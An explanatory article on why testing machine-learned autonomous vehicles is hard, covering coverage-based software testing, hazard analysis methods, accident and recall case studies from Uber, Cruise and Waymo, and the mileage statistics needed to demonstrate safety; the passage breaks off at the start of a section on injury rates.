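# Testing autonomous systems in safety-critical settings: why there is no agreed method, and why failures are hard to foresee

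## What is being tested, and how safety-critical software was tested before machine learning

An autonomous system senses its surroundings, chooses actions and carries them out without a person approving each one. Self-driving cars are the best-known example, but aviation, medicine and defence also use such systems. Engineers call a system safety-critical if its failure could kill or seriously injure people, and someone has to judge whether it is safe enough to release. Engineers have become very good at this for older technology. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) put the fatality risk of commercial jet travel in 2022 at 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, a person could fly every day for about 25,000 years, on average, before a fatal accident. The software methods behind that record assume that people wrote the program line by line to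 a specification. In autonomous systems, much of the software is instead a model that learned its behaviour from data.

Missy Cummings designed and tested unmanned systems for 20 years before becoming senior safety adviser at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency. In her 2023 IEEE Spectrum article, *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, she wrote that "AI failure modes are hard to predict" and that without government regulation and "clear industry standards", companies would cut corners to reach the market quickly.

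The article makes five points. Driving software moves human error from the driver to the programmer, where it stays hidden until something triggers it. Nobody can model every situation in advance, so failures take unexpected forms. Statistical estimates cannot replace judgement when information is missing, a point based on Cummings's wider theory of how people and machines reason. Models go out of date as buses, scooters and roadworks change. Finally, it is sensible for a single car to stop whenever it cannot resolve its uncertainty, but doing so can block a street and delay a fire engine.

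Under the first point, she disputes a statistic the industry often cites, that human drivers cause 94 percent of crashes. NHTSA's own report described driver error as the last event in a causal chain and warned against reading it as the cause. Despite this warning, Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, still cites the figure as a reason for interest in self-driving cars.

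A UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

### One pedestrian, from sensor to brake

Suppose a woman steps off the kerb 30 metres ahead of a car travelling at 40 kilometres an hour. The car will cover that distance in 2.7 seconds. She will walk nearly four metres in that time at an ordinary pace, which puts her in the car's lane.

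The first step is sensing. Cameras record coloured pixels, lidar produces a cloud of measured distances by timing reflected laser pulses, and radar measures speed from echoes. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the robotaxi company's account of its own practice, explains that its vehicles carry all three because lidar supplies the geometry, cameras capture signs and the colour of traffic lights, and radar works through heavy rain, fog and dust.

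Perception has to find the person in this raw data. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes this stage as detecting and classifying objects and estimating their position and speed. Here the output might be a box, the label "pedestrian" and a speed of 1.4 metres per second from the right. Kapse points out that a box and a label leave out the rest of the scene, for instance that she is hurrying towards a waiting bus. Prediction then extends her path several seconds ahead, and planning computes a path and speed for the car. Firm braking would stop the car in about 12 metres, which leaves roughly a second and a half for everything that must happen before braking starts. Control, the last stage, turns the plan into commands to the brakes and steering.

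Engineers call this design modular. Testers can inspect the output of each stage, which helps them trace a fault to the stage where it began. But the whole system can still fail when each stage passes its own tests, partly because an error in one stage can affect the next. In Kapse's example, perception misclassifies a traffic light, planning computes a path that would be correct if the light were that colour, and the car collides even though the planning software worked as intended. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) add in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that developers may tune a perception module to a detection score that is only weakly connected to good planning.

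The alternative is a single network that turns sensor input into steering commands. A small one called ALVINN followed roads in 1989. The modern reference point is *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016), by Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues at the chipmaker NVIDIA. They recorded about 72 hours of human driving and trained a network on the camera images, adjusting its 250,000 parameters until its steering commands came close to the drivers'. They wanted to avoid writing "if, then, else" rules about lane markings and other cars, and they succeeded. The drawback they reported is that nobody can cleanly divide the network into a part that extracts features from the road and a part that steers.

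Few current systems sit at either extreme. Guan and colleagues observe that many networks now called "end-to-end" keep structured intermediate outputs, which developers train together for the final driving task. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes such a design. Large learned models fuse the sensor data, forecast what other road users will do and generate the car's trajectory, while still producing explicit representations of objects and road layouts. A separate onboard layer checks each trajectory before the car follows it. This layer is also partly learned, and the article does not report how often the layer misses a bad trajectory.

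### Driver assistance and automated driving

What a test has to establish depends on who is driving. The industry usually uses a scale from the engineering society SAE, which has six levels, numbered 0 to 5. Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance. The car helps with steering or speed at Level 1 and with both at Level 2, but the human must stay engaged and ready to take control. At Level 3 the car does all the driving in certain conditions, and the human may disengage but must respond to a request to take over. Level 4 needs no human within the car's operating domain, which is the roads, weather, speeds and times it was designed for. Level 5 would have no such limits. An automated driving system (ADS) does the whole driving task within its limits without a human driver supervising, so the term covers Level 3 and above.

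Testing driver assistance means testing a car together with a driver whose attention may wander. An ADS has no supervising driver to catch its mistakes, so the software has to handle everything in its operating domain. Waymo calls gradual improvement of a driver-assistance system "a false summit", arguing that human supervisors deal with situations the car would otherwise have to handle alone. Waymo has a commercial interest in that argument, since some of its rivals are taking the gradual route. The distinction also matters for reading statistics. In IEEE Spectrum, Cummings counted at least 25 confirmed US deaths linked to "automotive AI", a term she uses for both kinds of car.

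### How engineers test conventional software

Civil aviation's version of the older method is well documented. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains it for DO-178B, the guidance developers used to obtain US approval for airborne software. DO-178C has since replaced DO-178B.

The work begins with a finite list of written requirements, each worded so that a test can determine whether the software meets it. Programmers write the code and record which requirement each part implements. Testers then write tests for each requirement, covering normal and abnormal inputs. They work out the expected results from the requirement rather than the code, because someone who starts from the code tends to accept whatever it produces as correct.

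Engineers also use structural coverage analysis to measure which parts of the code ran during the tests written from requirements. If some part never ran, a test or a requirement is missing, or the program contains something that nobody asked for. The check is meant to find this last problem, because tests written from requirements cannot by themselves reveal unintended functions.

The required test coverage depends on how dangerous a failure would be. For the most critical software, DO-178B requires "modified condition/decision coverage", which means the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome on its own. For example, a hypothetical emergency brake applies if the radar reports an object in the car's path (A), the time to impact is under two seconds (B), and the car is moving forward (C). Four tests are enough to meet the requirement for this rule.

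| Test | A: object in path | B: under two seconds | C: moving forward | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | true | brake |
| 2 | false | true | true | do not brake |
| 3 | true | false | true | do not brake |
| 4 | true | true | false | do not brake |

Suppose the programmer typed "or" in place of the second "and", so that the car brakes whenever it moves forward. Weaker standards of coverage can miss this error. Test 1 alone runs every line, and the faulty program passes it. The program also passes a test in which all three conditions are false, though the two tests together produce both outcomes, brake and no brake. Any one of tests 2, 3 and 4 exposes the error.

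The method also remains practical for rules with many conditions. A rule with *n* conditions has 2ⁿ combinations, but the method generally requires a minimum of only *n* + 1 tests. That means four tests instead of eight for three conditions, and 37 instead of about 69 billion for 36 conditions. Running all 69 billion at 100 tests a second would take almost 22 years. Rules this long are rare, but a survey of the software in five airborne units found two expressions with 36 or more conditions.

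This testing is expensive, and it does not prove that the software is good. In a presentation to nuclear regulators, Rick Kuhn of the US standards institute NIST put verification at 88 percent of the cost of life-critical aviation software, compared with about half for consumer software (Kuhn, in *Assured Autonomy*). Yet the four tests cannot show that two seconds was the right threshold, or that the radar will detect a person. Hayhurst and colleagues concede that nobody has defined an objective measure of software quality, which is partly why the industry relies on coverage.

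### Why the procedure reveals little about a neural network

If condition A in the braking rule comes from a neural network that labels part of a camera image "pedestrian", rather than from a radar echo, the rule still passes its four tests, but its result now depends on the label. The procedure fails at its first step for the label, because there is no written requirement for what a pedestrian looks like. Such a requirement is hard to write. For example, "upright, on two legs, between one and two metres tall" leaves out a wheelchair user and a child crouching to tie a shoe. Developers supply labelled pictures instead, and a training algorithm adjusts the network's parameters to reduce its errors on them.

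Without a requirement, there is nothing to trace the code to. The National Academies note that engineers cannot inspect the millions or billions of parameters in a large network to find gaps in what it has learned.

Coverage also fails for neural networks, because it is too easy to achieve. The program that runs a typical network repeats the same multiplications and additions many times. It runs practically the same lines of code for a photograph of an empty road as for one of a crowded crossing, so a single picture can give complete statement coverage. Kuhn states that modified condition/decision coverage cannot be used for neural nets. Researchers have proposed "neuron coverage", the share of a network's units that a set of tests activates, but Kuhn calls it an indirect measure with no clear relation to accuracy.

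Testers can still measure performance. Bojarski and colleagues at NVIDIA did so by counting interventions. In simulation, they reset the car whenever it strayed more than a metre from the lane centre, subtracted six seconds from the total time for each reset, and reported the remaining time as a percentage of the total. Ten resets in 600 seconds gives 90 percent. On a typical road drive in New Jersey, their car steered itself about 98 percent of the time, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another. Such a score applies only to the roads and weather in the test and does not identify the conditions under which the network fails. The team ended their paper by calling for methods to verify the network's robustness.

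The levels of performance are also far apart. The National Academies compare a 5 percent error rate, which is considered excellent on the image-recognition benchmark ImageNet, with the failure rates below one in a billion envisaged for critical subsystems under conventional standards. The comparison is loose, because mislabelling one image does not necessarily cause a crash and a car takes many images of the same person. Still, better training alone seems unlikely to close a gap of that size, and the Academies conclude that designers will have to build systems that make safe decisions despite substantial uncertainty in perception.

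Kuhn suggests measuring coverage of the inputs instead of the code. Four yes-or-no conditions have 24 possible pairings of values, and his example of four tests covers 19 of them, or 79 percent. The same measure helped explain why a model trained on 21,151 satellite images of aircraft from Southern California did worse on images from Northern California, while a model trained on only 10,849 northern images did no worse on southern ones. Of the pairings in the northern set, 12 percent never occurred in the southern set, while only 2 percent of the southern pairings were missing from the northern set. This result comes from one pair of datasets, and the method counts only the features that somebody thought to list.

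### Listing hazards in advance

Safety engineers have long made such lists. In the older of two common methods, failure mode and effects analysis, they go through a design part by part and record how each part could fail, what would follow, and how anyone would notice. For a self-driving car, one entry might describe condensation inside the front camera's lens, which lowers contrast so that the perception system detects pedestrians late. The proposed fix might be to add a heater and an automatic contrast check. Analysts usually score each entry for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and deal with the worst first.

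Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, objected that many accidents happen with every part in working order. Her system-theoretic process analysis treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts diagram who or what controls what, then ask whether each command would be dangerous if it were omitted, given, given at the wrong moment, or stopped too soon. For example, the car brakes for the woman at the kerb, she passes behind a parked van, the perception system loses track of her, and the planning system releases the brakes just before she reappears. No component has broken, so analysts working from a list of parts could easily miss this case, but they would find it by asking whether it would be dangerous to stop braking too soon.

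Leveson's method covers a wider range of possible problems, but both methods depend on analysts thinking of the circumstance that matters. The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 explicitly addresses this limit. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns risks that arise when a system works as designed but meets a situation beyond its abilities, or when people misuse it in foreseeable ways. The standard sorts situations into a grid, shown here with examples for a car that relies on cameras.

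| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A pedestrian on a marked crossing in daylight | A pedestrian in front of a low sun, which engineers know can dazzle the camera |
| **Unknown** | An odd situation that nobody listed and the car handles anyway | A combination that nobody listed and the car handles badly |

Engineers can address known unsafe situations directly, by changing the design or by keeping the car off the road when the sun is low, but they must first find the unknown ones. These can arise from combinations of ordinary conditions. Kuhn cites a failure to detect street signs, lane markings and pedestrians that occurred only when rain, the angle of the car and the direction of the sun combined. A test plan might well include each of these conditions on its own.

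Cummings cites phantom braking, in which a car brakes hard for no apparent reason, as an example of a failure that nobody had anticipated. By May 2022, NHTSA had received 758 complaints about it from owners of two Tesla models. A year later, in an IEEE Spectrum article, Cummings still described its cause as a mystery. Without knowing the cause, a tester does not know which conditions to reproduce.

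## What accident investigations show about failures that testing missed

Accident investigators start from a failure and work backwards, so they can find conditions that a test plan left out. Two federal agencies do most of this work on US roads. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructs selected accidents and makes nonbinding recommendations. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates defects and can order recalls. When a company recalls a self-driving car, it usually sends out new software and files a public account of the defect.

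These records also contain evidence about whether anyone could have foreseen the failure. In some cases, nobody had identified the hazard. In others, engineers had identified the hazard but not its triggering condition, the circumstance that exposes a weakness even though no part has broken. In still others, people knew about the problem and kept the cars on the road.

### A pedestrian outside the crosswalk

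On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test loop and was travelling at the speed limit of 45 miles an hour. The road was dry and lit by street lamps.

The NTSB found that the system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the crash. The car was still more than 110 metres away, and firm braking would have stopped it in about 40. But the software classified her first as a vehicle, and later as an unknown object and a bicyclist. According to *Blind Spot*, an account of the crash from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the software reset its tracking each time the label changed.

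A program needs several past positions to work out where something is heading. A woman who has moved three metres to the right in two seconds is clearly crossing the road. If the software discards her earlier positions, it has only one position and can't tell which way she is going. The system kept tracking her until the impact, but it never predicted her path correctly. It also made no allowance for people crossing where there was no crosswalk. Smart Cities Dive, a trade publication, summarised the NTSB's finding as a failure to program the car to react to jaywalkers.

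The pedestrian was partly in the car's lane 1.5 seconds before impact, and the system planned to swerve around her, having classified her as a stationary object. Moments later it detected a moving bicycle on a collision course and dropped the plan. At 1.2 seconds before impact, it calculated that it could no longer avoid a collision within its braking limits. Uber had designed the system not to brake in an emergency if braking would only make a crash less severe, so it relied on the human operator to respond. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles an hour. Firm braking from the moment the system recognised the collision might have cut the impact speed to roughly 23 miles an hour, ignoring the time the brakes need to build up pressure.

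In its road tests, Uber therefore assumed that an attentive person would catch what the software missed. Fortune (2019) reported that the company had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one less than five months before the crash. The NTSB found that Uber could review video of its operators but rarely did. The Volvo's factory-fitted collision-avoidance system might have added another layer of protection, but it switched off automatically during Uber's tests.

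There were good reasons to expect pedestrians at that spot. The median had a brick pattern that looked like a path, along with four signs telling pedestrians not to cross, and the nearest crosswalk was 380 feet away. The city counted 66 pedestrians there on one day in June 2018, though a musical event nearby had probably raised the number. Yet the ten-year crash history listed no pedestrian injuries on that stretch, so a test planner who looked only at crash records would have found no warning.

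Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified the woman correctly and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact. This is weak evidence that the software would prevent a different crash, because Uber's engineers already knew the details of this one.

### Braking for nothing

*Blind Spot* attributes Uber's decision to disable emergency braking and steering to the erratic behaviour of those functions. A car that brakes hard for no reason can cause a crash, so developers have to decide how strong the evidence of an obstacle must be before the software acts. Suppose the software scores how likely each detection is to be an obstacle, from 0 to 100, and gives a person in poor light 60 and the shadow of a bridge 65. With a threshold of 55, the car brakes for both, but with a threshold of 70, it brakes for neither and hits the person. No threshold would make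 it brake for the person but not the shadow, so the perception software has to get better at distinguishing them. A test that counts only missed pedestrians or only false alarms will make a bad threshold look good.

Phantom braking, in which a car brakes on a false alarm, is part of the same problem. Experts at first blamed the resulting rear-end crashes on drivers following too closely. In IEEE Spectrum, Cummings wrote that phantom braking affected both self-driving and driver-assisted cars from many manufacturers. She also cited a report in the German publication Handelsblatt of 1,500 complaints about braking in Teslas and 2,400 about sudden acceleration.

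Some cases of "phantom braking" have an identifiable cause, which may not be in the sensors. In June 2022 a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors company, began a left turn across oncoming traffic and stopped in the middle of the intersection. Its software had predicted that an oncoming Prius would turn, although the Prius was going too fast to do so. The Prius hit the robotaxi, injuring passengers in both cars. Phantom braking is therefore probably several faults with the same symptom. Drivers can describe the symptom in a complaint, but they seldom know what the software had computed.

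Before March 2018, Uber's engineers had disabled emergency manoeuvres because they worried that these would be erratic. Cummings's view that nobody had anticipated phantom braking therefore seems too strong as a description of the general problem. Engineers lacked a list of the conditions that trigger erratic manoeuvres.

### Two failures at Cruise

In March 2023 a Cruise robotaxi ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. Cummings reported that the crash surprised experts because the car carried lidar, radar and cameras. The lidar had detected the bus correctly. But a model had estimated where the back of the bus would be from the dimensions of an ordinary bus, and the software rejected the lidar data that contradicted this estimate.

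In Cruise's slightly different public explanation, the car had seen both halves of the bus, then lost sight of the front half but kept basing its prediction on how that half had been moving. In both versions, an inference overrode a good measurement. Cruise recalled the software in 300 vehicles. To reveal the fault, testers would have needed a bus that bends, probably with its front half out of view. Tests of the lidar alone or with a rigid bus would have missed it.

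The second accident, on 2 October 2023, was much worse. A human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, struck her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour. She survived with serious injuries.

Pulling over after a minor collision is normally sensible because it clears the lane, but it was dangerous here because a woman was under the car and the software had lost track of her. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023 and changed how the software responds after a crash. California had already suspended the company's driverless permits, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

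### School buses, before and after the fix

Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights with its stop arm out. Waymo's cars had software for this, but in the autumn of 2025 some of them slowed or stopped for a bus and then drove on while children were still getting on or off.

Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars had long had a feature to keep them from holding up priority vehicles such as buses. It caused no trouble around stopped school buses until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. After that, the system could wrongly classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car would move off to get out of the way.

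The failure appeared only when a car used the new prediction method and the old courtesy feature together at a stopped school bus, and then only in certain circumstances. Tests of the prediction method on its own might have shown an improvement, and tests of the courtesy feature would have shown no change.

Waymo's monitoring detected the first known event on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October, and the company had updated every affected car by 17 November. In December, Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

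The school districts' records suggest this explanation was incomplete. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reported that Austin's district had documented 19 illegal passes, including one with a student still in the road. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) said that Atlanta's schools had reported six cases "since May". Any case from before the August release must have had a different cause.

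Waymo cars continued to pass stopped school buses after the fix. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, describes a case in Austin on 12 January 2026. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The software had stopped the car correctly, and the violation resulted from the human check that Waymo had added for safety. A test of the car without its remote staff would not have revealed this failure.

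Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reported that the NTSB is also investigating a pass by a Waymo vehicle in Austin on 25 March. On 9 November 2026 NHTSA announced a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reported that most of the incidents NHTSA was examining had happened after the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

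### Closed lanes, floodwater and emergency scenes

When Waymo opened its freeway service to the public in 2025, Pierre Kreitmann, one of its software engineering directors, told reporters that construction and police activity can be different on freeways (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*). The cars were taken off the freeway the following year because of construction and police activity.

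| Date in 2026 | What happened | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix, in six events | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its handling of closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area | Waymo restricted freeway driving again, recalled 3,871 vehicles and began to resume service on 25 June |
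| 1 October to 6 November | Cars entered closed freeway lanes in eight incidents | Waymo narrowed the conditions in which its cars could use freeways |
| 9 November | Three more cars entered a marked construction area | California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, and Waymo suspended freeway service elsewhere |

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributed the spring events to software that either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding some other freeway hazard. Better cone recognition alone would not fix the second problem, because a car can detect cones and still drive between them. The June update addressed both problems and made the cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone.

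The autumn figures come from Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese newspaper article on Waymo's later recall filings. In one of those incidents, on 5 November, three cars entered a closure on Route 101. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reported that the next day another car tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, California's motor vehicle department noted that the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and the corrective work after May. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reported that Waymo must show that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles to get the ban lifted.

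On 19 November Waymo filed another recall over closed lanes, covering 4,488 vehicles. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported that the company had no permanent fix at the time and was relying on the freeway suspension.

A second recall filed that day concerned a collision in May. An officer directing traffic by hand signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it stopped. Crossing vehicles then hid the officer from view. When the intersection ahead looked clear, the car moved off without permission and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind an obstruction. Waymo found that the software did not reliably retain an officer's command once the officer was out of view, and finished installing a fix on 6 November. Eight years earlier, Uber's software had also discarded information it still needed. Testers can look for this weakness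 by hiding a person or signal partway through a scenario, but they have to think of doing so.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40-mile-an-hour limit detected floodwater that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and drove in. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers 3,791 vehicles, Waymo described the defect as slowing without stopping on higher-speed roads. The car would have passed a detection test, because the fault was in how it responded to the water.

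As an interim remedy, Waymo limited where and when its cars could drive, using weather controls and map changes to keep them away from faster roads that might flood. This works only if someone can predict which roads will flood. In May Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, CBS News reported.

On 8 July 2026, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to the developers of driverless cars about "a clear pattern" of interference with emergency workers. The letter (NHTSA, 2026) listed cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. Morrison wrote that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases.'" He called the problem a "functional insufficiency", a term from ISO 21448 for a design that is inadequate even when every part works.

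"Edge case" was the industry's own phrase. Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, had used it in 2025 for a car that drove around a stopped school bus. The label matters because it suggests that a developer can reasonably deal with the situation after launch. Earlier incidents also supported Morrison's objection. Three years earlier, Cummings had described Cruise cars driving through firefighting scenes and over downed power lines, and one firefighter had to break a car's window to get it out of the way.

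The letter made a demand but named no company and set no performance standard, as a legal summary pointed out (Mondaq, 2026), although NHTSA was planning one. It also gave no count of incidents, so readers can't use it to tell whether the problem was growing faster than the fleets.

### The power cut and Perrow's argument

Some of these failures look like evidence for a theory that the sociologist Charles Perrow set out in *Normal Accidents* (1984), after studying the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve there had stuck open, but it appeared closed on the control panel because the indicator light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Operators believed the system had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling. Each step made sense to the people taking it, but the combination of steps wrecked the reactor.

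Perrow argued that two properties make such accidents inevitable in the long run. One is interactive complexity, where parts affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. The other is tight coupling, where one event leads quickly to the next, leaving little chance to intervene. Testing each part separately cannot reveal these accidents, because they can happen without any part failing in a way that looks serious by itself. Perrow also warned that extra safety devices can make matters worse by adding interactions.

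During the San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025, which affected 130,000 customers at one point, Waymo cars stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Waymo had planned for dark traffic lights: its cars treat them as four-way stops and sometimes request confirmation from remote staff that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many cars requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

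An example with invented numbers shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute and normally receive five. If a power cut raises the number they receive to 30 and they keep answering 20, the backlog grows by ten a minute. After an hour, 600 requests are waiting, and a car that sends a new one will wait half an hour for an answer.

Perrow's account fits much of this. A car at a single dark signal would probably have passed any reasonable test. But the confirmation request, itself a safety measure, linked cars that had been driving independently by making them wait in the same queue.

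The claim that such accidents are inevitable fits the blackout less well. Anyone who knew the number of cars, the rate of requests and the size of the staff could have calculated the backlog in advance. Telephone companies and website operators routinely run load tests for this reason, and Waymo could have simulated a blackout across its whole fleet and counted the requests. There had also been a warning. In 2023, Cummings described how 20 Cruise cars lost contact with their remote centre and caused a huge traffic jam. The coupling was also looser than at a nuclear plant. Smart Cities Dive reported that Waymo was able to tell its fleet to pull over and then bring the cars back in waves. It then issued an update that gives the cars more information about regional power cuts.

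The school-bus recall is stronger evidence for Perrow. The fault arose because a new prediction method changed the effect of an older courtesy rule, so nobody could have found it with simple arithmetic. Still, testing the whole car at a stopped school bus after each software release, with enough variations, might well have caught it. Both cases support his point about testing parts separately, but neither shows that testing the whole system would have failed.

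Researchers at Berkeley disputed Perrow's claim that accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly coupled systems. In the 1980s they studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which ran such systems with very few accidents. The researchers credited constant training, overlapping checks and a habit of reporting small errors. Perrow's supporters could reply that a good record so far does not rule out a future disaster, but that reply makes the theory hard to refute. It is also hard to measure how complex a system is before something has gone wrong with it.

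### How many of these failures were unforeseen

Sorting the cases by what people knew beforehand gives a lopsided result.

| What the record shows | Cases |
|---|---|
| The hazard was on nobody's list | Probably the Cruise dragging |
| People had listed the hazard but missed its triggering condition | The articulated bus, phantom braking, the first school-bus failures, the power cut, the hidden traffic officer, the flooded road |
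| People knew about the problem and the cars kept driving | Tempe, the later school-bus failures, freeway construction zones, emergency scenes |

The dragging is the most likely example of a hazard that nobody had listed, though even that is uncertain. Cruise had certainly considered collisions with pedestrians, but only its internal hazard lists could show whether its analysts had considered a pedestrian trapped under the car while it pulls over.

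Some placements in the last row also need qualifying, because Uber's and Waymo's failures were of different kinds. Uber left a known weakness in place and then removed one of the people meant to compensate for it, so better management could have prevented the death without any advance in testing. Waymo's case is a harder problem for testers, because the company repeatedly changed its software and restricted its cars, yet similar incidents followed even after it validated a fix for a hazard it knew about.

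Sorting cases this way also requires deciding how precisely to describe a hazard. Every developer has listed "the car hits a pedestrian" from the beginning, so no fatal pedestrian crash is unforeseen under that description. Probably no developer had listed "the car hits a woman pushing a bicycle across a lit road at night, 380 feet from a crosswalk, after its software has reclassified her several times." The table uses a level of detail between these two, roughly what a competent test planner might write as one line of a plan. Narrower descriptions would move several cases up a row.

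Even so, these cases suggest that self-driving cars don't fail mainly in bizarre situations. They involved stopped school buses, roadworks, fire engines and people crossing away from a crosswalk, which are all ordinary parts of driving. In most of them, testing more variations of known hazards and keeping cars out of a situation until a fix had been shown to work there would have helped more than adding new hazards to the list.

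### What case reports leave out

Hindsight makes all of these judgements look easier than they were. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a description of a little-known nineteenth-century war and asked how likely each of several outcomes had been. Those he told that a particular outcome had occurred rated it as more likely, and they were largely unaware that knowing the answer had influenced them. An investigator who knows that a car hit an articulated bus likewise sees the missing test as obvious, but before the crash it was one of thousands that engineers could have run.

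The cases are also a skewed sample. NHTSA told Waymo in its opening letter that it had begun its first school-bus investigation after a media report of a single incident. Austin's violations are well documented partly because the school district's buses carry cameras that film passing vehicles. Failures that are filmed, injure someone or anger an official are therefore more likely to be recorded than near misses on an empty road. The companies also write their own recall filings, and outsiders can rarely check the causes they give.

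A list of failures does not give a failure rate. Waymo received 12 school-bus citations within about seven weeks, while its fleet was driving around 2 million miles a week, according to NHTSA's figures. That is one citation for roughly every 1.2 million miles, but the cars met no school bus on most of those miles. A more useful rate would divide the citations by the number of stopped school buses the cars met, which Waymo's filing does not give. Human drivers break the same law. On the January morning in Austin when the remote worker answered "No", five other vehicles also passed the bus.

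## What the mathematics says testing can prove

The arithmetic for calculating a failure rate from failures and miles can also be used to calculate how far a car would have to drive to support a claim about its safety. Because deaths are rare even with human drivers, a claim about the death rate would require more miles than any company could drive before releasing a car.

### Driving without a death

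Suppose a car has a chance *p* of a fatal failure in any one mile. Its chance of getting through a mile without one is 1 − *p*. If every mile is an independent trial with the same risk, its chance of getting through *n* miles without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is tiny, this is almost exactly e^(−*pn*).

A tester wants to rule out a risk of *p* or more. If the risk were that high, the car would complete *n* miles without a death with a probability of at most e^(−*pn*). The tester therefore picks a distance that makes this probability small, and calls it 1 − *C*, where *C* is the level of confidence. Setting e^(−*pn*) equal to 1 − *C* and solving for *n* gives:

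*n* = −ln(1 − *C*) / *p*

To rule out a given failure rate with 95 percent confidence, the car must drive without failure for about three times the average distance between failures at that rate, because −ln(0.05) is about 3.

In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the US research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to give statistical evidence that they are at least as safe as human drivers. Human drivers on American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so self-driving cars would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

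Here, 95 percent confidence means that a car exactly as dangerous as a human driver would pass the test only 5 percent of the time. It does not mean that a car which passes has a 95 percent chance of being safe, since that also depends on how likely the car was to be safe before the test.

The test also rejects many cars that are safer than human drivers. A car with half the human death rate would complete the 275 million miles without a death only 22 percent of the time, and a car ten times as safe as a human driver would do so 74 percent of the time. If the tester plans to allow one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles.

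### Showing that a car is better than a human driver

Companies usually want to claim that their cars are safer than human drivers. Demonstrating a modest improvement takes far more driving than demonstrating a large one, because the number of deaths varies by chance, and that variation can hide a small difference.

If an autonomous car's death rate were 20 percent below the human rate, we would expect it to have 2.4 deaths over 275 million miles, compared with about 3 for human drivers. That difference is too small to detect. Over 5 billion miles, we would expect 43 deaths for the car and 54 for human drivers. The car's count would vary randomly by roughly its square root, which is between 6 and 7, so a gap of 11 is just large enough to pass the usual statistical test.

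Even then, the test would have only a 50 percent chance of detecting the improvement, because the car might have an unlucky run. Kalra and Paddock calculated that raising that chance to 80 percent would take 11 billion miles. Detecting a 5 percent improvement equally reliably would take 215 billion miles, or nearly 10,000 years of driving for the fleet of 100 cars. Halving the improvement to be detected roughly quadruples the distance required.

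Injuries and crashes are more common than deaths, so they need less driving:

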